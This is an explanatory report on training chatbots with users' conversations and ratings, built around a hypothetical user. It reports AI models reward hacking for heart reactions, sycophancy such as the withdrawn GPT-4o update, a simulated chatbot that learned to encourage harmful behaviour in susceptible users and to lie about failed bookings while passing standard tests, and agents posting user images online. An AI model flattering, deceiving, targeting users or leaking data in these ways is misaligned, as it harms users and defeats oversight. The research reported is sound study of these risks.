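The percentages in the second row are relative. Per million replies, hearts rose from about 1,000 to 1,097 in the moderate version and 1,280 in the aggressive one. The aggressive result is much more secure than the moderate one, which is shaky. The moderate version's 95% confidence interval runs from about 7 to 187 extra hearts per million, and the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one person can send many.

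The extra hearts came mostly from role-play, relationship support and companionship. The chatbot became more cheerful, used more exclamation marks and began signing off with phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!" It did this because people often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. In some chats, the aggressive version said goodbye over and over to a user who hadn't finished. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model gets a higher score without doing what the score is supposed to measure.

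The helpfulness score comes from a reward model, so its fall shows that annotators would like the new replies less, which isn't quite the same as the replies helping users less. But both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Someone like Marta might benefit more from a question about her other test results than from a warm goodbye.

### Meta's corrections

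Jin and colleagues, most of them also at Meta, wanted to use what people write instead of what they click. They took the 26.51% of WildChat messages that contained feedback and had a model revise the reply each user had complained about. These revisions supplied the preference pairs. In a second method, which needed no complaint, the chatbot wrote 64 replies to a request, and a reward model picked the best and worst for that user.

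To do this, the researchers had a model summarise each person's past conversations into a profile, or "persona". Marta's might record that she likes lab results explained for a beginner. Because it draws on her whole history, it could also include her worry about iron. In a sample of 5,000 users, 84.5% of profiles showed a preference for serious, formal replies and 4.9% for casual, friendly ones. Training on these profiles would produce a very different chatbot from training on hearts. The two signals come from different users, though, so the contrast doesn't show which is more accurate.

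An AI judge compared the models' replies with ChatGPT's original ones. The starting model, a small version of Meta's Llama, won 32.5% of the time. After training on revisions guided by users' complaints, it won 52.0%. A control model trained on replies rewritten without the complaints won 46.3%, so the complaints accounted for fewer than 6 of the 19.5 points gained. The second method raised the score on a standard benchmark, AlpacaEval 2.0, from 20.9% to 77.9%, but the same method without profiles reached 77.0%.

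This may understate how useful corrections are. The researchers had replaced ChatGPT's replies in the training data with Llama's, so some complaints would have been about text that was no longer there. They also found the data very noisy. Training on revisions gained only 2.5 points in the test against ChatGPT without a quality filter, compared with 23.4 with the filter in the same analysis.

The study also reports that average reasoning scores across four benchmarks rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. But this result is weak evidence about real conversations, because the users were simulated and pointed out errors that human annotators had already marked in maths solutions.

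### Do corrections make models better?

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* that training with users' complaints sometimes makes models worse. They took conversations in which a user had complained and had a stronger model write new replies, either from the original request alone or with the complaint in view. Then they trained two small models to imitate those replies. With WildChat data, using the complaints raised the models' scores on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions written by researchers, from 6.38 to 6.86 and from 5.77 to 6.32. On WildBench, which has longer and harder questions from real users, it lowered their scores from 27.97 to 23.38 and from 51.66 to 31.80.

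Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are already clear, and that a model trained to guess unstated wishes may follow clear instructions less closely. They also found that messages that led to positive feedback were slightly more toxic than average, partly because people praised chatbots that answered requests they should have refused.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the feedback is useful and the tests are flawed. They had models revise faulty replies with and without the user's feedback. On 1,000 examples from real conversations, feedback raised the share of fixed problems from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one. When only the revision made with feedback fixed the problem, an AI judge comparing the two revisions picked the fixed one just 34% of the time for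 the large model and 54% for the small one. Since Liu and colleagues also relied on AI judges, they may have missed real improvements.

This reply is only partly convincing. Don-Yehiya and colleagues counted a problem as fixed if the revision addressed the feedback, which favours revisions written using that feedback. On real conversations, their automatic check agreed only weakly with human annotators. They also tested revisions of individual chatbot responses, whereas Liu and colleagues trained models, as a company would do with Marta's chat.

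This is difficult partly because one message can call for several kinds of change. Marta might write that the chatbot has misread the units, that she'd like the answer as a table, and that she needs an idea for dinner. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that splits such messages up. It would correct the units error in the model's general behaviour, apply the table preference only where it seems wanted, and learn nothing from the dinner request. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' filter classified only 47.9% of the feedback they extracted as something that should apply to everyone who asks the same question.

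Splitting doesn't settle whether the user is right. A correction far from anything the model would have predicted may contain knowledge the model lacks or may be a mistake, and the model can't reliably distinguish the two. Wang, Su and colleagues (2026) call this the "Signal-or-Noise Dilemma" in *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs*. They keep such corrections out of the part of the system that writes answers and use them to train a separate critic.

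*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results with a simpler method. The method shows the model the user's next message, checks which tokens in the earlier reply become less likely, and trains the model to use those less. Training on 14,000 WildChat conversations raised the scores of a model with 8 billion weights from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval 2.0 and from 62.5 to 63.3 on a test of knowledge. A smaller model gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on difficult maths and coding prompts.

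### How much do real conversations add?

Real requests probably help a good deal, because they show developers what people want. In Ouyang and colleagues' tests, contractors preferred InstructGPT to a baseline model 73.4% of the time. They preferred versions of GPT-3 trained on two public collections of language tasks to the same baseline less than 30% of the time. The comparison favors InstructGPT, since the test prompts came from the same service as its training prompts, and it was also trained on the contractors' labels.

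Users' reactions can replace some paid judgments. Peng and colleagues trained a reward model on 186,000 reactions, without annotators comparing replies. On a test designed to catch misleading style, it scored 69.7%, while much larger conventional reward models scored at most 62.8%. On another test it scored 86.0%, well below the best model's 95.1%. The team also had to correct 572 cases in which people had complained about a justified refusal. In a smaller version of the model, leaving out this correction reduced accuracy at recognising proper refusals from 90.4% to 28.5%. Meta likewise kept its annotator-trained reward models for helpfulness and safety alongside the heart reactions.

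Synthetic data is harder to compare with real user data. Jin and colleagues found that simulated users were enough to improve reasoning, at least in a subject where annotators could mark the errors in advance. Jackson and colleagues argue that simulated programmers are a poor substitute for real ones. They report that training on live reactions made Cursor's edits 2.28% more likely to stay in the user's code and dissatisfied follow-ups 3.13% less common, but they don't say how much the same effort would have gained without user data. GitHub says that training on interactions from employees of Microsoft, its parent company, led people to accept more suggestions in several programming languages, but it gives no figures.

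The size of the benefit for the large chatbots is unknown. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google haven't published a comparison of the same model trained with and without consumers' conversations, or shown how much worse a model gets when fewer people take part. Most of the public experiments use models far smaller than the ones these companies sell. Both Jin and colleagues and Peng and colleagues found that, for the same amount of data, training worked better when the data came from more users. This doesn't show that companies need to collect from everyone by default, because Jin and colleagues' diverse group had only 1,268 people, against 10 in the comparison group. An opt-in programme at a company with hundreds of millions of users could easily be larger than that, though the people who joined might not be typical.

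## How does training on users' reactions change models and their users?

Training on users' reactions pushes a model towards replies that people like. Suppose Marta returns to the chatbot a month after her blood test, angry with her brother Tomas, who still hasn't told their parents about his haemochromatosis. She wants to tell them herself. The chatbot could say that she is right and her parents deserve to know, or it could ask what Tomas is afraid of and suggest that she talk to him first. Marta would probably give the first reply a thumbs-up. But whether it was good for her depends on what happens in her family over the next few months, and her rating is collected before then.

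Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when doing so makes its answers less accurate or harms the user's interests. Training on user ratings can produce it without anyone intending it. If users give more thumbs-up to responses that agree with them than to responses that disagree, training on those ratings will make agreement more common.

### What a thumbs-up measures

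In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an AI classifier to examine more than 500,000 conversations that Claude users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. They looked for conversations that might leave the user with false beliefs, or in which the user handed a moral judgement or personal decision over to Claude. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average.

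The classifier was also used to detect signs that harm had already happened. Conversations in which users had acted against their own values on Claude's advice, often with regret, got a lower share of thumbs-up than average, while those in which users had come to believe something false got a higher share. This pattern is consistent with ratings reflecting only the harms that users notice.

The evidence is correlational. Users chose whether to rate replies, and nobody knows how they would have rated more challenging ones. Severe problems were also rare in a separate sample of 1.5 million ordinary conversations. The most common, a risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand.

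### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's models, and withdrew the update within days because it made the model too sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself.

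OpenAI's automated tests before release generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but they didn't specifically mention sycophancy, and OpenAI had no pre-release test for it. The company gave the positive test results more weight than the testers' doubts and released the model.

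The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each chat), and on Monday it began restoring the previous model.

The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this problem because its measures included users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI had also just added to the training. A model trained to please users will tend to score well on such a test.

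OpenAI's "early assessment" was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose the main signal gives a frank reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has weight $w$ and the main signal has weight $1-w$, the total scores are

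$$\text{frank: } 0.8 - 0.3w \qquad\qquad \text{flattering: } 0.6 + 0.3w$$

The frank reply scores higher as long as $w$ is below one third. At $w = 0.3$ it scores 0.71 and the other reply 0.69, while at $w = 0.4$ it scores 0.68 and the other 0.72. A small change in $w$ can therefore change which reply the training favours.

The post-mortem doesn't give the real weights or compare versions with and without the thumbs signal, so it can't show how much of the sycophancy came from ratings. Other research has a similar gap. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that some kinds of sycophancy can increase after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), but that it is often unclear whether the learned reward, the optimisation or both are responsible.

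### A simulation in which a model chose its targets

The GPT-4o update was so obviously sycophantic that OpenAI noticed within days. A model that flattered or misled only a few people would be harder to catch. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on ratings could produce such a model.

The researchers started with a small, safety-trained model and put it in four kinds of conversation. In one, users told a therapy chatbot about a temptation, such as drug use. In another, they asked for a booking that failed because of an error they couldn't see. The other two involved advice on risky choices and political questions. Other language models played the users and rated the replies. The researchers trained the model on the best- and worst-rated conversations, had it hold new ones, and repeated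 the process.

At first, all the simulated users would reward harmful replies, and the chatbot soon learned to encourage drug use and to claim that failed bookings had gone through. The researchers then made the therapy conversations more realistic by having only some users reward encouragement of harmful behaviour. These users' descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the other users' descriptions implied independence. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage them in harmful behaviour and to give everyone else appropriate advice. It also learned to target them when their descriptions didn't mention gullibility, so it must have used other cues.

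A random check of this chatbot's conversations would mostly find good advice, because 49 in 50 users got it. The chatbot's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity were also about the same as before training.

Two safeguards only partly worked. Adding safety examples, even when they made up 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful advice but improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests. Using another AI model to filter out harmful examples often helped, but in the booking conversations, the chatbot stopped lying and began talking people out of their trips instead.

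Williams and colleagues used only simulated users and decided in advance that some of them would reward harmful advice. The 2% is therefore an assumption, not an estimate of how many people are susceptible. The experiment shows that a model can learn during training to identify such people, if they exist and something in the conversation distinguishes them from other users.

Simulated users may also behave differently from real ones, so a simulation can get even the direction of an effect wrong. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that real people were less sycophantic than the chatbots they talked to, while simulated users were more sycophantic than the chatbots. When real people became more sycophantic, the chatbot tended to do the same, but when simulated users did, it tended to become less sycophantic.

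Real chatbots often do have information about what a user is like, because they save memories. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), Jain, Park and colleagues collected two weeks of ordinary chats from 38 people and summarised them into memory profiles. Adding a profile made Gemini 2.5 Pro's advice 45% more sycophantic and Claude Sonnet 4's 33% more, but didn't significantly change GPT-5.1's. The profiles had this effect without any retraining, so Marta couldn't prevent it by turning off her training setting.

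### What agreeable replies do to people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed what they had done or disapproved of it. On seven-point scales, those who got the endorsing chatbot felt about one point more in the right and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the replies about 9% higher in quality and were 13% more willing to use the chatbot again.

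The effects on people's judgement were larger in the other two experiments, which used invented conflicts. Participants in these also wrote to the other person in the dispute. About 75% apologised or admitted fault after a disapproving reply, compared with 50% after an endorsing one.

These experiments had no neutral chatbot, so part of the difference may come from disapproval making people more apologetic. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) included one. Its largest study assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none, and those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it over three weeks. The sycophantic group rated its satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 in the neutral group. It also ended up nearly as inclined to take personal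 problems to the chatbot as to friends and family. Both effects are small, about a fifth of a standard deviation, and the conversations covered topics where agreement was likely to be harmful.

Compared with the neutral group, people who used the sycophantic chatbot spent about as much time with others, felt about as well understood by them and were no less intellectually humble. In a separate study of 1,099 people, one sycophantic conversation about a conflict didn't make participants blame the other person more than a neutral conversation did. This supports the suspicion that disapproval explains some of what Cheng and colleagues found, although the two teams asked different questions.

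People may choose a sycophantic chatbot even after trying others. When 500 people tried all three of Ibrahim and colleagues' chatbots without labels, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They were more likely than people who chose a different chatbot to say that their choice understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

More flattery doesn't always earn better ratings, though. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of one model: the default, one instructed to put accuracy first, and two instructed to be more agreeable. In a test where a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version finished with the right answer 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the default and 8.7% for the most agreeable. But among 200 people who discussed policy questions with one of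 the versions, those who got the accuracy-first version felt the least respected and were the least satisfied, rating their satisfaction 3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41 for the default. The two agreeable versions weren't rated significantly higher than the default, which was already quite sycophantic.

Training on these ratings would teach a model to avoid disagreement, even though the disagreement didn't measurably harm people's work. Another 198 people got help with emails, and their final emails were about equally good whichever version they used. But Naveed and Fain couldn't separate the effect of disagreement from that of tone. If people disliked the accuracy-first version because it was cold, a developer could make it warmer without making it less honest.

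A chatbot can also mislead people by choosing which true things to show them. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), participants tried to discover a hidden rule about numbers. Those who saw random examples that fitted the rule discovered it 29.5% of the time, nearly five times as often as those who used an ordinary chatbot. The ordinary chatbot had about the same effect as one told to confirm people's guesses.

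### The feedback loop in numbers

If a chatbot changes what people think and say, and a company trains the next chatbot on those people's conversations, the influence can build up in a feedback loop. A simple model shows when the influence levels off and when it keeps growing.

Let $u_n$ be how far the users of model $n$ lean towards blaming the other person in a family quarrel, in points above what a fair outsider would think. Let $m_n$ be how far the model's replies lean the same way. Without any chatbot, people lean by 10 points. Then

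$$u_n = 10 + k\,m_n, \qquad m_{n+1} = c\,u_n$$

Here $k$ is how much each point of lean in the replies moves users, and $c$ is how much of the users' lean the next model picks up in training.

Suppose $k = 0.5$ and $c = 0.8$. The first model learns from people who haven't used a chatbot, so it leans by 8 points, and its users move to 14. The second model leans by 11.2, and its users move to 15.6. The third leans by about 12.5, and its users move to 16.2. Each increase is 0.4 times the previous one, because $ck = 0.4$, so users end up at $10/(1-0.4)$, or about 16.7. The first model causes 4 of the 6.7 extra points, and retraining on its users and their successors causes the other 2.7.

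If users trust the chatbot more, so that $k = 1.5$, then $ck = 1.2$ and each increase is larger than the last. Users move to 22, then 36.4, then 53.7, and keep going until something outside the equations, such as contrary evidence, stops them. The company can also reduce $c$ by filtering the conversations or giving more weight to other signals. In the first example, halving $c$ would leave users at 12.5 instead of 16.7.

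Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, analyse a more detailed version. In it, one chatbot and $N-1$ users are trying to estimate some unknown quantity. Each user has some evidence of their own and also listens to the chatbot, whose estimate is based on the users' estimates. Users treat the chatbot as an independent source, so they count their own earlier opinions twice. If $\lambda_1$ is the chatbot's trust in each user and $\lambda_2$ is each user's trust in the chatbot, the group has zero probability of settling on the truth when

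$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$$

With 100 users, trust of just over 0.1 in each direction is enough to meet the condition. The trust required falls as the number of users grows, but a chatbot trained on hundreds of millions of users gives each one very little weight. If it averages over its users, so that $\lambda_1 = c/(N-1)$, the number of users cancels out and the condition becomes $c\lambda_2 > 1$, which has the same form as $ck > 1$ in the simpler model.

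### Which parts of the loop have evidence

The individual links in the loop have better evidence than the complete loop.

| Link | Main evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| People rate agreeable replies higher | Cheng and colleagues; Naveed and Fain | Observed in experiments, though extra flattery doesn't always help |
| Training on ratings changes the model | Meta's heart experiment; OpenAI's GPT-4o update | Observed, but OpenAI made several changes at once |
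| An agreeable model changes its users | Cheng and colleagues; Ibrahim and colleagues | Observed, with small effects over three weeks |
| The changed users' chats push the next model further | Qiu and colleagues | Modelled, with weak evidence from real chats |
| The model targets susceptible users | Williams and colleagues | Simulated only |

In the first of two tests of the complete loop, Qiu and colleagues gave 100 AI agents opinions on topics such as population decline and had them repeatedly consult an AI "authority" that summarised what they all thought. On all four topics, the agents' opinions converged near one end of the scale. Their agreement isn't surprising, since they had no new evidence and hardly anyone else to listen to.

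The other test used about 740,000 conversations from WildChat, the public collection of ChatGPT logs. If the loop narrows people's thinking, users should raise a smaller range of ideas after each new version of the model. On the main measure, which covered moral, political and religious ideas, the trend in diversity turned downwards after all three version changes the researchers could study. But over the whole period, diversity fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. When the researchers followed the most active users individually, all six measures pointed towards less diversity, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

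The WildChat result is weak evidence for the loop. New model versions differ in many ways besides having newer training data, and a narrower range of topics doesn't mean that people's beliefs have changed. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and suggest that AI companies run randomised experiments, since the companies have the data and control the models.

Sharma and colleagues found that the share of rated Claude conversations that could distort users' beliefs or decisions rose during the year they studied, especially around June 2025. This rise might also fit the loop, but people may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started leaving ratings. The researchers don't attribute the rise to any one cause.

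The evidence is better for a faster loop that happens within conversations, without retraining. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) studied chat logs from people who had shown delusional thinking. A statistical model in which the person and the chatbot influenced each other fitted the logs much better than one in which the influence came mainly from the person. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) argues mathematically that even a perfectly rational user can be drawn into a delusional spiral. This loop could affect Marta whether or not anyone trained on her chats.

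### Using conversations to reduce sycophancy

Companies can also use conversation data to find where their models are too agreeable. OpenAI was monitoring user feedback, among other signals, when it recognised this problem in GPT-4o, and it says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

In 2026, Anthropic sampled a million Claude conversations and used an AI classifier to find those in which people wanted personal guidance. In results quoted by Willison (2026), Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The classifier checked whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged and gave only as much praise as an idea deserved. Anthropic then worked on training data for relationship guidance. Its next model, Opus 4.7, was sycophantic half as often in that area as Opus 4.6,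 and also improved in other areas. Anthropic used the conversations to find where Claude was going wrong, but judged this by its own criteria rather than by users' approval.

Companies can also keep users' preferences from dominating the reward. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to get Claude to take over a user's judgement, generated up to 32 replies to each, and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. This barely changed the share of harmful replies. Unlike users' ratings, the reward model didn't favour such replies, but it didn't reduce them much either. The researchers suggest training on how things turn out for users in the longer term. That would fit Marta's case better than a thumbs-up, but the company would have to ask her about Tomas months later, or keep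 following her conversations.

### What users would need to know

If Marta allows training, her reactions help determine how a later model talks to other people. Tomas, for example, might one day ask that model whether he has to tell his parents. Her own influence on the answer would be tiny, but she is agreeing to a system that learns from what pleases its users. This is separate from the usual privacy concerns about training, such as who reads a chat and how long the company keeps it.

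A notice that covered this would tell her that ratings can make a model more agreeable as well as more useful, and what the company does to prevent the added agreeableness. It would also tell her that opting out keeps her chats out of training but doesn't protect her from a model trained on other people's approval. Better information wouldn't settle whether she has the right to permit effects on those other people.

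These changes also affect users. A university ethics board approved the study by Ibrahim and colleagues, and participants gave informed consent before they talked to a sycophantic chatbot. OpenAI released the April 2025 update to ChatGPT's users without announcing it, because it expected the change to be subtle. The company has since promised to announce even subtle updates, and to test some of them first on people who opt in.

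## Can personal details come back out, and can a user withdraw?

Once a company has Marta's chat about ferritin, other people could learn what she wrote in several ways. Staff or contractors could read it. The stored copy could leak, or a court could demand it. A model trained on it could repeat parts of it. An AI agent, a model that can run code or use websites on its own, could send it elsewhere while the company is using the chat for training.

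The most routine of these risks is that a person will read the conversation, since OpenAI alone employs hundreds of contractors to rate real chats. The other risks are harder to measure, and turning off the training setting protects Marta from some much better than from others.

### Leaks and court orders

A stored chat can leak whether or not anyone trains on it. In January 2025, the security company Wiz found that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, had left a database of more than a million lines of logs, including users' chats, open to anyone on the internet. Some breaches expose less. After a security incident at Mixpanel, an analytics company that OpenAI used, OpenAI said the data at risk was limited to account details of its API users, such as names, email addresses and approximate locations.

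Courts can require companies to keep far more data. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for training on its articles without permission, and other news publishers later joined the case. They wanted ChatGPT's logs because these could show how the chatbot used their work. In May 2025, the court ordered OpenAI to keep logs it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered even chats that users had deleted, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI starts retaining all ChatGPT user data*. An OpenAI notice quoted by Willison says the order affected the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and much of the API, but not the Enterprise or Edu products.

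OpenAI's duty to keep everything ended on 26 September 2025. In an October update to *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), OpenAI said the Times still wanted it to keep a set of user data from April to September. If Marta had deleted her chat that June, OpenAI might have kept it long past its usual 30-day limit for deletion.

The publishers also asked for the logs themselves, and Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) describes the resulting dispute. The publishers requested 120 million chats in July 2025 and accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million with identifying details removed. In October, OpenAI proposed to search those 20 million and hand over only the chats that involved the publishers' works. In November, a magistrate judge ordered it to produce all 20 million, and a district judge upheld the order in January 2026.

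The court found enough protection for users because the sample was small compared with the tens of billions of logs OpenAI keeps, OpenAI would de-identify it, and a protective order limited how the parties could use it. The district judge also contrasted the chats with secretly recorded phone calls, because users had given OpenAI their data voluntarily. Marta did give OpenAI her blood test voluntarily, but she did it to get an answer and would hardly have expected a newspaper's lawyers to receive it.

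An individual user was also more likely to have a chat in the sample than its size suggests. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that OpenAI drew the sample at random from chats between December 2022 and November 2024. Suppose OpenAI held 20 billion logs from that period. Each chat then had a 1 in 1,000 chance of selection, but a person with 500 chats had a 39% chance that at least one would be selected ($1 - 0.999^{500} \approx 0.39$). The sample excluded business and API customers. Those exclusions don't suggest that consumers who had turned off training were any less likely to be included.

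In July 2026, the publishers asked the judge to penalise OpenAI. They accused it of deleting chat logs and of hiding for two years that it had tools to search them for the publishers' content, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. A spokesperson quoted in AsiaOne's *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026) called the allegations false and said OpenAI was defending its users' privacy. Handing over fewer logs would protect users but leave the publishers with less evidence. As of 2 November, the judge had still not decided whether training on the articles was lawful, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

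### The 53 images

On 25 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had sent data from its internal training and testing systems to outside websites. Mills (2026) reported in *OpenAI models posted user images online in latest security episode* that the company had found 53 cases in which agents posted images that users had put into ChatGPT. The images went to image-hosting sites, under links that the sites didn't list publicly. This was the first publicly known case of OpenAI's agents mishandling user data.

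*OpenAI's rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a statement from OpenAI: "This is not an appropriate use of this data." OpenAI said the leaks happened before it added safeguards in response to an earlier incident. When the leaks were disclosed, hosting companies had removed most of the images, but some were still online.

All the images came from people whose ChatGPT data OpenAI could use for training. Mills describes them as users who "had not opted out". According to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI admits to posting ChatGPT users' photos online* (2026), OpenAI said they had agreed to let it train on their data. That second description would be inaccurate for any user who had never heard of the setting.

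Before training, OpenAI removes account details and filters out names, contact details and account numbers. Three people familiar with the company's practices told Reuters that personal information can remain afterwards, according to The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI investigates rogue AI agents after ChatGPT user images leaked*. A photo of a lab report, like Marta's, would be hard to filter because the patient's name and date of birth are usually printed on it. OpenAI declined to say whether the 53 images showed real people or were AI-generated, or when its agents had posted them.

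OpenAI probably hasn't told the people affected. The company says it can't link the images to user accounts, so it has no obvious way to find out whom to tell. If one of the images was Marta's blood test, she would probably never know. OpenAI did notify dozens of third parties about its agents' behaviour, but these were organisations whose websites or services the agents might have harmed.

The figure of 53, small for a service with hundreds of millions of users, covers only the cases OpenAI had found by then. The Brussels Times notes that it was unclear whether this meant 53 images or 53 users with several images each. OpenAI expected its wider review to take months.

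This is the clearest recent case in which the training switch protected people. It didn't affect users who had opted out in time, or business customers unless an administrator had opted in. It also shows that permission to train carries a risk most people wouldn't think of. A user might imagine a training program processing her photo once, but OpenAI's agents could open the images and send them to other websites.

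### What models memorise

A model can memorise passages of its training text and later reproduce them. If the same passage appears many times in training, the small adjustments to the weights add up, and the model may then be able to continue it word for word.

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues, 2022) found that models reproduce more of their training text when they are larger, when the text appears more often in the data, and when the prompt includes more of the original passage. Marta's chat appears once, so it is much less likely to be reproduced than a famous speech that appears many times. She is at greater risk if she pastes the same summary of her family's medical history into every chat.

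A model's limited capacity also protects Marta. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated in *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?* that GPT-type models can store about 3.6 bits per weight. At that rate, a model with a billion weights could hold about 450 megabytes. If it trained on 10 trillion tokens, or roughly 40 terabytes of text, it could store about one part in 90,000. It therefore couldn't memorise most of the data, but this doesn't show whether Marta's chat is in the part it keeps.

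Researchers have repeatedly shown that the training text a model memorises can include personal details. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) recovered more than 10,000 passages of ChatGPT's training text with about $200 of queries. Of the outputs tested for personal details, 16.9% contained some that the model had memorised. *Extracting Books from Production Language Models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) got Gemini 2.5 Pro to reproduce about 77% of the first Harry Potter book nearly word for word. That is close to the worst case, because copies and quotations of the book are all over the internet.

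In ordinary use, models rarely reproduce training text verbatim. OpenAI told the court in October 2026 that its expert had found 24 verbatim reproductions in the sample of 20 million chats, or 1.2 per million, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). The figure comes from one side in a lawsuit, although OpenAI says the publishers' own experts found similarly low rates. It is also a poor guide to what a determined attacker could extract, since most of the users in the sample weren't trying to extract anything.

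These studies tested for text that the researchers could check, mostly web pages and books. Outsiders can't do the same for private chats, because they would need copies of the chats to compare with the output. So only the companies could measure how often a chatbot memorises conversations like Marta's.

### Why removing names isn't enough

De-identification reduces the harm if a model repeats a chat or a contractor reads it. But the filters mainly detect names, addresses and numbers, and people are often recognisable from their circumstances.

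Suppose a filter removes every name from Marta's chat, and a reader guesses which town she lives in. The town has 50,000 adults. If 1 in 250 has a brother with haemochromatosis, that leaves 200 people, about 100 of them women. If 1 in 50 of those women had a ferritin test that month, only two remain, and perhaps only one has a brother who is hiding the diagnosis from their parents. These fractions are invented, but any set of unusual details reduces the number of possible people in the same way. Marta's parents, the people Tomas didn't want to find out, would recognise their own family at once without doing the arithmetic.

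Language models have made this kind of detective work much easier. In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews that an AI interviewer had conducted with professionals about their use of AI. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Tianshi Li (2026) examined 24 of the interviews with scientists. Li used widely available models with web search to link six of them to particular scientific works and, in some cases, to identify the person interviewed. Scientists who discuss published work are easier to find than most people, but Marta's chat contains much more sensitive facts.

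A company could remove more, but the details that identify people are often the ones that make their conversations useful. Replacing "brother with haemochromatosis" with "relative with a medical condition" would protect Tomas much better. However, the later model would learn less from the chat, because the brother's diagnosis was the reason for suggesting a genetic test.

### A limit on any one person's influence

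Differential privacy takes a different approach. Instead of deciding which words are sensitive, the developer limits how much any one person's data can change the finished model. Let $D$ be a dataset that includes Marta's data and $D'$ the same dataset without it. A training procedure $M$ is differentially private if, for every set $S$ of possible finished models,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

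and the same holds with $D$ and $D'$ swapped. The number $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) sets how far the two probabilities can differ, so a smaller value means more privacy. The number $\delta$ is a tiny allowance for cases in which that limit fails.

If an insurer thinks there is a 1% chance that Marta's chat was in the training data, the odds are 1 to 99. With $\varepsilon = 2$, and ignoring $\delta$, no analysis of the model can raise those odds by more than a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, or about 7.4, so the probability can reach at most about 6.9%. With $\varepsilon = 10$, the factor is about 22,000 and the limit is above 99%. The insurer might never get near that limit in practice, but the mathematical guarantee no longer rules it out.

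*Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, Chu and colleagues, 2016) describes the usual way to train a model with differential privacy. The software works out how each example would change the weights, shrinks any change above a set limit, adds the changes together and adds random noise. The limit stops an unusual chat from having an especially large effect, and the noise hides the effect that remains.

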